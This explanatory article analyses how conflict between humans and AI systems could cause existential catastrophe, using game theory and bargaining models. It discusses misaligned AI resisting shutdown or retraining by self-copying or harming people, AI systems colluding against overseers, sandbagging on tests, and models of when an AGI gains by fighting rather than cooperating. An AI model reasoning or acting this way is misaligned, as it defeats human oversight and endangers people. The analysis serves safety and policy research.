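# Conflict among humans and AI systems as a source of existential risk

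## What conflict scenarios are and how they differ from single-agent takeover

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the best-known account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such a catastrophe, a single AI system takes control of the world and nobody can stop it. In a conflict scenario, opposing parties fail to settle a dispute that they could have settled, and the resulting war or escalation causes the catastrophe. The parties may be humans and AI systems, several AI systems, or rival groups of humans.

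In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein describe a company that owns an AI system whose goals overlap 40% with the company's own, and that could replace it with a system whose goals overlap 80%. The company wants to switch off or retrain the old system. If the old system can plan ahead, it has strong reason to resist, since either step would keep it from achieving its goals. If it resists by copying itself to outside servers or harming someone, the state steps in on the company's side, and the system then has reason to act against the state too. The company and the system might well both prefer a deal to a fight that either could lose. For instance, the company could leave the system some computing power to use as it liked, in return for useful work such as research on a cancer cure. But Salib and Goldstein think that under present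 law the dispute would probably end in a fight.

### The basic terms

The AI system in this story is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it can do most of the work humans do, and it is misaligned. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* defines an AI system as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers call this property intent alignment, and a system that lacks it is misaligned. The standard example, which Christiano used on the podcast AXRP (2021), is a system that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. Because the definition covers only what the system is trying to do, an aligned system can still misjudge what its operator wants, and the operator need not be peaceful.

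In a single-agent takeover, one misaligned AI system, or many copies acting as one, takes control from humanity. Copies count as one agent because, as Salib and Goldstein reason, systems that have identical goals and can coordinate behave like a single decision-maker. Official documents tend to use a broader term, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to scenarios in which "one or more" general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The term covers an unopposed takeover and would also cover the aftermath of a war that humans had lost. Experts disagree a good deal about how likely loss of control is. A world is multipolar when several AI systems, or several groups equipped with AI, hold comparable power.

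Takeover differs from conflict mainly in how strong the AI side is when the dispute breaks out. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals, as with GPT-4, which its owner can turn off. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. A moderate-power system, which has some chance of winning and a real chance of losing, falls in a wide band between these two, at roughly human level with large error bars. Strategy matters only in that band. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) compares the extreme case to humans stepping on ant-hills. As the gap in strength grows, the stronger side expects to lose almost nothing by fighting, and the two sides no longer have anything to bargain about.

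Conflict scenarios and single-agent takeover overlap. A takeover attempt becomes a war if it meets capable resistance, and the AI side can take over by winning a war. A system may also be moderately powerful only briefly, in which case the period when bargaining matters would be short.

### Who fights whom

Three pairings come up in the literature, and they need different things to go wrong.

A possible war between humans and AI systems presupposes misalignment, since the AI side has to want something its human overseers do not. Goldstein allows the AI side to be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a union, corporation or government of AI systems that differ from one another, so it need not be a state with an army. Most wars today are civil wars, and Goldstein suggests that a war between humans and AI systems could also be one, with both populations living under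 the same government.

AI systems may fight one another, and even a complete solution to intent alignment would not rule this out. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two hostile groups of humans each align an AI system to their own narrow interests, the systems inherit the hostility. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, arguing that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can bring about disaster.

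Human groups may fight over AI or with its help. One state might attack another to stop it from building AGI first, or commanders in a crisis might rely on a language model's advice. Hammond and colleagues note that companies such as Palantir have already built military planning tools on language models. In these conflicts, the AI system is something the groups fight over or a tool they use, and it need not have any goals of its own.

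Real conflicts would probably involve more than one of these pairings. A war between two states whose AI systems choose the targets is one example. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that problems of cooperation arise among humans, machines and organisations. Distinguishing the pairings is still useful, because a remedy for one may not help with another.

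### A payoff table

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest tool is a table that lists what each player gets from each combination of moves. Salib and Goldstein use one with two players, humans and AI systems. Each player can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Humans count as attacking if they shut an AI system down or retrain it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to humans, and the second is the payoff to AI systems.

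| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the AI systems attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI systems leave humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore humans' best response whatever the AI systems do, which makes it a dominant move. The table is symmetrical, so attacking is dominant for the AI systems as well.

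A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. The only one in this table is mutual attack, which pays each side 1,000, even though mutual restraint would pay each side 3,000. An outcome is inefficient if some other outcome would make at least one player better off and no player worse off. Mutual attack is the only inefficient outcome of the four. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

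The same table shows how takeover differs from conflict. An unopposed AI takeover is the lower left cell, where humans hold back, the AI systems attack, and humans get nothing. That is the worst cell for humans, but it is not inefficient among these four outcomes, because any move away from it leaves the AI systems worse off. Mutual attack is inefficient, because both players would prefer peace. Methods that rely on the parties' own interests, such as negotiation or inspections, can therefore help avoid mutual attack, but they can do little against an agent that expects to win without losing anything.

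Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order rests on assumptions. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains resources, that attacks destroy some of what there is to gain, that striking is better than being struck, and that two attacks destroy more than one does. A different order would produce a different game. If attacking a peaceful opponent paid only 2,500, restraint would be the best response to restraint, and peace would be a second equilibrium that the players could reach if they trusted each other. If mutual attack paid less than zero, the best response to an attack would be to give way, as in the game of chicken. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge both alternatives but chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the best-known model of such situations and the hardest to escape. Those are decent reasons to study it, but they are not evidence that humans and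 AI systems would face those payoffs.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A game with two players and two moves leaves out much of what can go wrong among many AI systems. In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues classify these failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share the same goal. In one experiment, two language models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of yielding to the right, the other an Indian convention of yielding to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. For instance, after German petrol stations adopted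 pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers, apparently because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something another does not, as the seller of a used car does, and has reason to hide it.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
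- Selection pressures: training and market competition favour agents with undesirable traits, such as aggression or deceitfulness.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the stock market crash of May 2010.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot bind themselves miss good deals, and agents that can bind themselves are able to make credible threats.
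- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has, much as a termite colony builds a mound.
- Multi-agent security: many agents together open up new ways to attack and new things to attack.

Much of this was a forecast when it was published. In *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Hammond and colleagues had no case study of risky emergent agency among advanced systems.

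Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" very broadly, for any inefficient outcome among agents with mixed motives, including wars, lawsuits and overfishing. The conflict scenarios that bear on existential risk are a small and extreme part of this category. They involve costly conflict, which leaves all parties worse off than some settlement they could have reached, on a scale that could end humanity or ruin its prospects. Information asymmetries and commitment problems are the main explanations for such conflict, followed by selection pressures and destabilising dynamics.

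Miscoordination is a lesser worry at that scale. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to resolve much of it, whereas greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse. Collusion matters because AI systems that combine against their overseers would turn a multipolar world into a contest between humans and a single AI side.

Multi-agent risk has become a standard heading in surveys of AI risk, though most safety research still studies one system at a time. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, has a category for groups of agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, has the same category. One anonymous expert in the poll was less concerned about "a sudden takeoff of the first AGI" than about many connected agents whose speed and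 division of labour outstrip human control. This is a single opinion, but it shows that concern about multi-agent risk is not always concern about war, since these agents are dangerous because they work together so well.

### Why fight at all?

Fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. In the table above, peace leaves 6,000 to share, while mutual attack leaves 2,000, or 1,000 for each side. If the parties could divide the 6,000 as they liked, any division that gave each side more than 1,000 would leave both better off than war. Parties capable enough to wage such a war should be able to recognize this.

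Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states keep fighting wars even though wars destroy lives and wealth. Even a winner would have done better to get the same final terms without fighting, however small the losses and however large the prize, unless a party enjoys fighting for its own sake. Fearon distinguished three sorts of answer. Leaders may be irrational, they may be rational but order wars whose losses fall on soldiers and citizens, or they may weigh all the risks and losses properly and still end up fighting.

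Irrationality is an awkward explanation for the behavior of AI systems that are by assumption very good at planning, though it could still explain the behavior of the humans. The explanation that the harm from war falls on other people has a clear counterpart in the AI case. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company that replaces its misaligned system keeps the benefit, while the risk of retaliation extends to anyone who might take the company's side, possibly all of humanity. Fearon concentrated on rational leaders who take all the harm from war into account, and he argued that an explanation of their wars must show what stops the parties from finding a deal that both prefer, not just that war can look attractive.

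By that standard, the prisoner's dilemma is an incomplete explanation. It leads to war partly because the players can't make a binding agreement, but it doesn't explain why humans and AI systems couldn't make one. Salib and Goldstein reply that neither side could credibly promise to leave the other alone, since nobody would be left to enforce the promise after a successful attack. But human rivals often face the same problem, and Goldstein points out that most of their conflicts never become wars.

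## Why humans and AI systems might fight when both would lose by it

Fearon uses a bargaining model to explain why rational parties might fight when both would lose by it, and Goldstein applies the model to humans and AGI. In the model, two rational parties can always find a peaceful settlement if they agree on their chances of winning and can keep their promises. War becomes possible when either condition fails.

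### The bargaining range

Two parties, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and B wins with probability 1 − *p*. The winner takes the pot, but the fighting destroys a share *d* of it. On average, A gets *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

A will therefore accept any share of at least *p*(1 − *d*). B wants at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so it will let A have at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The shares between these limits form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both parties prefer to fighting. The range has width *d*, the share that war would destroy. (Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is the least B would accept.) If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both parties.

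If one side is much more likely to win, the range shifts but doesn't narrow. If A's chance of winning is 0.9, A's share runs from 0.72 to 0.92. B then gets between 0.08 and 0.28, which is poor but still better than a war B would probably lose.

Fearon's own version gives each party a separate cost of war, *c*A or *c*B, and the range of settlements runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. In his example, two players who can't agree on how to split $100 may each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Each expects $30 from fighting, so any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off. Separate costs matter in the AI case because the two sides might not suffer equally. Goldstein notes that biological and chemical weapons may not harm AI systems. Suppose the odds are even and war would cost humans 0.2 and the AI side nothing. The two sides could still settle, with humans getting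 between 0.3 and 0.5 of what is at stake.

The result depends on three assumptions: A has some true probability of winning, even if nobody knows it; neither party enjoys gambling for its own sake; and the parties can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon considers all three mild, and points out that parties can usually divide a prize by adding side payments or drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. The assumption about gambling seems less likely to hold for AI systems. State leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have, but nobody knows what attitude to risk an AGI would acquire in training.

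### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose the parties disagree about the odds. A puts its own chance of winning at *a*, while B puts A's chance at *b*. A wants at least *a*(1 − *d*). B will concede at most 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*), which equals *d* + *b*(1 − *d*). No settlement is acceptable to both when A's minimum exceeds B's maximum, which happens when *a* − *b* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*).

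If *d* is 0.2, this threshold is 0.25. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, A wants at least 0.56 and B offers at most 0.52, so they fight. If A lowers its estimate to 0.6, it will settle for 0.48 and they can make a deal.

The over-optimism needed to start a war rises quickly with the damage the war would do. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, two parties who were each certain of winning could still agree to an even split, since each would expect to get only half by fighting. Over-optimism is therefore a poor explanation for a war that both sides expect to destroy most of what they are fighting over. It can still lead to an existential catastrophe when the expected damage is low, because the loser may lose everything.

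Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, at least one party must have private information, meaning it knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. But each should also realize that its estimate leaves out whatever the other knows. Both could gain by sharing what they know, so an explanation of war has to account for why they don't.

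Fearon answers that each party also wants a good deal. If looking strong brings better terms, a party will claim to be strong whether it is or not, so its rival learns nothing from the claim. If its strength depends on surprise, it will hide that strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about both armies but could not use it to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and revealing the war plan might have ruined it. An AI system that had found a way into a military network would be in a similar position, since humans would block it as soon as they learned of it.

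Parties can also agree on each side's odds of winning and still fight, if one doesn't know how bad war would be for the other. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each, and each is equally likely to win a war. War would do 0.1 of harm to A, and A thinks it would do either 0.1 or 0.4 to B, with equal probability. B will accept any demand up to 0.5 plus the harm war would do to it. If A demands 0.6, B always accepts. If A demands 0.9, half the time B accepts and A gets 0.9, and half the time B fights and A can expect 0.4. That averages 0.65, so A does better to demand 0.9 and run a 50% risk of war. Fearon proves that, under broad conditions, the best demand carries some risk of war.

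Even so, private information doesn't make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines which crises end in war. Fearon's model can show what would make war between humans and AI systems more likely, but not whether one will happen.

### Would humans and AI systems disagree?

Goldstein gives seven reasons why the winner of a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to predict:

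- Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of victory.
- The fighting might be over information and control of the internet, with little precedent.
- Weapons may affect machines and people very differently.
- No earlier war between humans and AI systems exists to learn from.
- Humans can't read an AI system's plans from its inner workings.
- AI systems behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training.
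- AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds.

These reasons suggest that both sides would be uncertain about who would win, but not that they would disagree. If neither side has any idea who would win and both put the odds at even, the range still runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Only each side's average estimate matters in the model, so shared uncertainty does not narrow the range.

Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives three reasons to expect the estimates to diverge. Humans and AI systems may analyze evidence differently. Humans may be overconfident, since many doubt that an AI system could ever be a real adversary. And both sides will bluff, which may work better than usual when nobody is sure how strong AI systems are.

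Bluffing is the explanation that best fits a theory of rational war, but it requires private information. Of the seven reasons, only the opacity of AI systems clearly provides such information, and only if a system knows its own plans and abilities better than its overseers do. In an unfamiliar situation, the system may not know them either.

The other two fit less well with Goldstein's assumption that both sides act more or less rationally, but they could still matter. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had lowered their estimate of their chance of winning because a rival refused to back down, though rational leaders would do so if the rival might know something they don't. He thought limits on human reasoning might cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. Overconfidence could also have a large effect. If *d* were 0.2, humans who felt certain of winning would demand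 at least 0.8, and the AI side would refuse if it put the humans' chance of winning below 0.75.

Goldstein's remedies for information failure include better tests of capabilities relevant to war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. Testing has become more difficult since he wrote. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. AI companies could help by publishing more of what they know. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of its AI research that AI systems do, how well humans oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Such figures would narrow a disagreement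 only if both sides believed them, and a system that wanted to look weak could deliberately do badly on tests.

### Promises that neither side can trust

Two parties may agree exactly on their odds of winning and still fight, because at least one can't credibly promise to keep to a settlement. Fearon illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Salib and Goldstein use this same prisoner's dilemma to model humans and AI systems, and the bargaining model shows when it arises.

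Let A win with probability *f* if it strikes first and *s* if B strikes first. A peaceful share now has to be worth more to each party than a surprise attack. By the same algebra as before, no division satisfies both once *f* − *s* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), even if the parties agree about everything. With *d* at 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, so peace fails if whichever party strikes first wins 65% of the time, because the gap is then 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

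Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons before that July. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve. Goldstein does not count them among the main causes of a war between humans and AI systems, and concentrates instead on shifts in power and a shortage of focal points that might keep a war limited.

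### Why a declining party might attack

A power shift is a change over time in each party's chance of winning a war. Suppose humans and an AI side have one unit of resources to divide now and another later. Humans would win a war with probability 0.8 now but only 0.1 later. A war now would settle both rounds, and the winner would take both units, minus the 20% that the war would destroy.

War now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to humans. If they keep the peace, the most they can get now is the whole first unit. Later the stronger AI side sets the terms, and it has to offer humans only what they could expect from fighting then, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.08 = 1.08 to humans, so they attack.

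| | Humans | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Peace, with the AI side setting the later terms | at most 1.08 | at least 0.92 |
| Peace, with a binding promise of 0.4 to humans later | 1.40 | 0.60 |

The AI side would prefer to avoid this war. It could give humans the first unit and promise them 0.4 of the second, which would leave both sides better off than fighting would. But in the second round it could break the promise and give humans only 0.08. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust the promise unless something makes it binding.

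An attack by a declining party on a rising one is a preventive war. Fearon stresses that the declining party attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it fears a later attack. It doesn't need to suspect the rival of bad intentions, because the rival's incentive to break its promise comes from the change in power. Goldstein adds that the rising party may see the attack coming and strike first.

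In this example, humans attack only if their later chance of winning will be below 0.35. If their present chance were below 0.625, they wouldn't attack no matter how far it was going to fall, because the AI side could prevent an attack by giving them the first unit. Over two rounds, a party is tempted to start a preventive war when it is well ahead and expects to fall far behind.

A longer future gives the declining party more reason to attack, because a concession today makes up for less of what it will lose. In Fearon's version the rounds never end, and each party values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one. The declining party attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *c*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising party's chances of winning now and later, and *c* is the declining party's cost of war. If δ is 0.9 and the AI side's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.9 as before, the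 left side is 0.61. Even if *c* for humans equaled the value of a whole round, the right side would be only 0.01. With these values of δ, *p*₂ and *c*, humans would attack if their present chance of winning were above 0.2.

Goldstein expects power to shift towards AI systems for three reasons. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. New abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems, which could make progress self-reinforcing. Sudden jumps worry him most, because rational parties may be able to avoid fighting over a gradual shift by repeatedly adjusting the terms of their bargain.

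### Off-switches and self-improvement

Some concessions themselves shift power between the two sides. In 1939, Stalin wanted a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Goldstein sees the same difficulty in two likely disputes between humans and AI systems. Humans would want a reliable way to turn a system off, but a system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker and could expect worse terms later. AI systems would want freedom to improve themselves, but granting it would weaken humans. Goldstein thinks there is no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI side.

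War over AI self-improvement seems avoidable. By Fearon's analysis, a dispute over strategic territory can lead to war only if even the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes each side's odds of winning. Humans could allow AI systems more computing power or research in small steps and renegotiate after each one. The danger would return if one small step caused a large jump in the systems' abilities.

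An off-switch is harder to divide, because whoever holds a working one has nearly complete power over the AI system. Drawing lots for control would be fair, but a loser that could fight might refuse to accept the result. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues more generally that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. Several parties could share control of the switch so that none could use it alone, but the AI system would then have to trust them not to act together.

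### How fast the balance is changing

AI systems already greatly speed up the development of their successors, at least at one leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, about fifteen interviews with staff, and internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators.

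The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

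These figures mostly concern tasks with clear answers and do not measure anyone's chance of winning a war. More capable AI systems also strengthen humans, as long as the systems do what humans want. But the figures do suggest that humans have less time to negotiate terms or improve oversight. If progress is twice as fast, they have half as long.

Warnings may also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As in Fearon's account, those who know most about a system's strength have a reason to keep that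 knowledge private, though here the motive is commercial.

### Capping the growth of capabilities

Goldstein suggests several ways to make war less likely, including legal rights that would let AI systems trade with humans. Another of the suggestions, limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and banning recursive self-improvement, deals most directly with power shifts. Humans can decide not to train a more powerful AI system, an option that declining states usually lack. Germany could not make that choice about Russian military power before 1914, because Russia was building it.

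A cap could still allow some progress. In the two-round example, it would only have to keep humans' later chance of winning above 0.35. If that chance were 0.4, peace could give humans up to 1.32, compared with 1.28 from war. The AI side would get at least 0.68 from that peace, compared with 0.32 from war, so it should prefer the cap to a fight. Fearon makes the same point about states, arguing that a rising state can gain by limiting its new strength if doing so averts an attack.

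OpenAI argued for a cap on AI capabilities in November 2026. It based its case on the need for human control, not on a theory of war. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) could become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

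A limit on AI systems' strength relative to humans fits the bargaining model, because only relative strength affects each side's odds of winning in that model. The shift in power would stay small as long as the limit loosened no faster than humans gained strength and control. Loosening it faster than that would only postpone the shift.

OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Researchers often express the same thing as loss, where a lower number means better prediction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also raised three problems.

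Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Developers could also change their loss figures by adjusting how they train or test a model. A cap on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

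The first problem is serious for anyone hoping to prevent a power shift, because the AI side's real strength could jump even while a cap on loss held. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Another approach is to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* Deciding which work counts is difficult because companies would have reason to relabel their work to avoid the limit. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

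All of these caps depend on promises among humans. Each developer could gain by exceeding the limit while its rivals held back, so the developers face a commitment problem of their own. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Governments could enforce a limit on AI systems, but only while humans still had the power to do so.

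### Where the model applies

The model applies only while the two sides have comparable power, and a fast power shift could end that period before they negotiate anything.

The AI systems also have to be able to act together. Goldstein describes how separate systems might learn to do this, starting with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pooling money for research that benefits them all, and later setting up police forces to protect themselves, funded by taxes. They could also coordinate through large corporations run by AI systems. Such coordination is not inevitable. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. He suggests building AI systems with varied designs that think in different ways, which would make it harder for them to coordinate.

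If AI systems are kept from coordinating, they can't wage an organized war, but nobody can make a deal on their behalf either. Goldstein thinks that loosely coordinated systems could still fight a guerrilla war within a human state. Such a war might be less likely to end in a human defeat, but harder to settle.

Humans may not act as one party either. In the calculation above, humanity is a single decision-maker comparing 1.28 with 1.08, but in practice some companies and states would profit from the systems that others wanted to attack. Those who profited would oppose a preventive war, which could stop it from happening. The same division could also prevent a settlement, because a government that promised to leave AI systems alone could not bind other governments.

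## How a limited conflict could become total

The bargaining model deals with how a war starts, but not how far it goes. Goldstein describes a limited war as one in which a side may fight only to get better terms in a later settlement. In a total war, each side tries to disable the other completely. Many separate decisions lie between these extremes, such as whether to invade the other side's territory, kill civilians or use nuclear weapons. A limited war between humans and AI systems could do great harm without threatening humanity's survival, so the existential risk depends heavily on what would keep a war limited.

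### When restraint pays

Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side either limits the war or fights without limits. Humans' payoffs come first, as in the earlier table.

| | AI side: total war | AI side: limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: total war** | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0 |
| **Humans: limited war** | 0 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

Suppose humans think the AI side will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 0.4*q* to them, and total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.2*q*. Humans therefore do better by holding back only if *q* is above 0.5. Likewise, the AI side does better by holding back only if it thinks the probability that humans will hold back is above 0.5.

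Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Its two equilibria are mutual restraint and mutual total war. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither side wants to break a limit that it expects the other to keep, so the danger comes from doubt about whether the other will keep it.

The two sides might need different levels of confidence that the other will hold back. If the AI side could get a payoff of 0.3 from total war even when humans fought back without limits, it would hold back only if it was more than 75% sure that humans would too. Humans who knew this would have more reason to doubt that the AI side would hold back.

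### Focal points

A focal point is an option that stands out so clearly that people settle on it without discussion, each expecting the others to do the same. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes some informal tests. Schelling asked 40 people to claim a share of $100 without consulting their partner, knowing that both would get nothing if their claims came to more than $100. Thirty-six claimed $50. In another test, participants played commanders of two opposing forces who had to draw the same boundary on a map or fight. On one side, 14 out of 22 drew it along a river, as did 14 out of 23 on the other. The rest drew so many different lines that almost none would have matched.

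Schelling concluded that unspoken limits in war have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His main example is the restraint over poison gas in the Second World War. Each side could guess the rule "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War, the line between atomic and other weapons worked similarly. A limit also gives a retreating army somewhere to stop. If it falls back to a river, the enemy can believe it will make a stand there, but if it gives up the river, no later position is as convincing. Both sides may respect a limit partly because they might not find another in time if it broke.

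Goldstein argues that many of these limits would be missing from a war between humans and AI systems. An army that spares enemy civilians can hope that the enemy will spare its own, but if any AI system can switch to military work, there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare. AI systems may have no territory with farms and homes. Their data centres may be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing many people. Biological weapons would harm only humans, who would have no equivalent weapon to give up in exchange for a ban.

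Tit for tat, the strategy of treating the other side as it last treated you, has the same problem. It supports restraint because each side knows that a breach will bring a matching response. But if an AI system poisoned a city's water supply, humans could not respond in kind. They might cut the power to a data centre instead, and the AI side might regard that as a much bigger attack and respond accordingly.

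AI systems run on chips in large buildings that need a lot of electricity, and a nuclear strike would destroy those as surely as it would destroy homes. Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons may be no more threatening to AI systems than other weapons are, which overstates the differences between AI systems and humans. Humans would also have a strong reason not to bomb data centres in cities.

### Striking first out of fear

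A pre-emptive strike is an attack by a side that expects the other to attack first. Fear alone can cause one, even without a shift in power. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could grow between two rational players as each took account of the other's fears.

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models a similar problem between humans and a single AGI. Humans either trust the system or try to shut it down pre-emptively. The system either cooperates or fights for control. Human payoffs are again listed first.

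| | AGI cooperates | AGI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | high / high | very low / value of a takeover |
| **Humans pre-empt** | moderate / 0 | low / low |

The game can have both a peaceful equilibrium, in which humans trust the system and it cooperates, and a violent one, in which humans try to shut the system down first and it fights. Humans who expect a fight do better to act first, and a system that expects to be shut down gains nothing by cooperating. The peaceful equilibrium disappears if the system would gain by taking over even when humans trust it.

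Saklakov calculates when an AI system does better to fight humans than to cooperate with them. The system earns 1 unit of reward in each period that it runs, and values each period at a fraction γ of the one before. Humans shut it down in each period with probability *p*, so cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). A takeover carries an immediate penalty of *C* but removes the risk of shutdown, and is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. If γ is 0.9 and *C* is 5, a takeover is worth 4. Cooperating is worth 5.26 when *p* is 10%, so peace can last. When *p* is 20%, cooperating is worth 3.57, and the system does better to fight.

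Saklakov holds *p*, the probability of a human attack, fixed when solving the game, but notes that an AGI that expected an attack would have more reason to fight. In this example, it would turn hostile once *p* rose above about 17%. Humans who became nervous and tried to shut the system down more often could therefore create the hostility they feared, even if the system's goals stayed the same. Humans might even attack a system that did not want to fight, because they could not be sure of its intentions.

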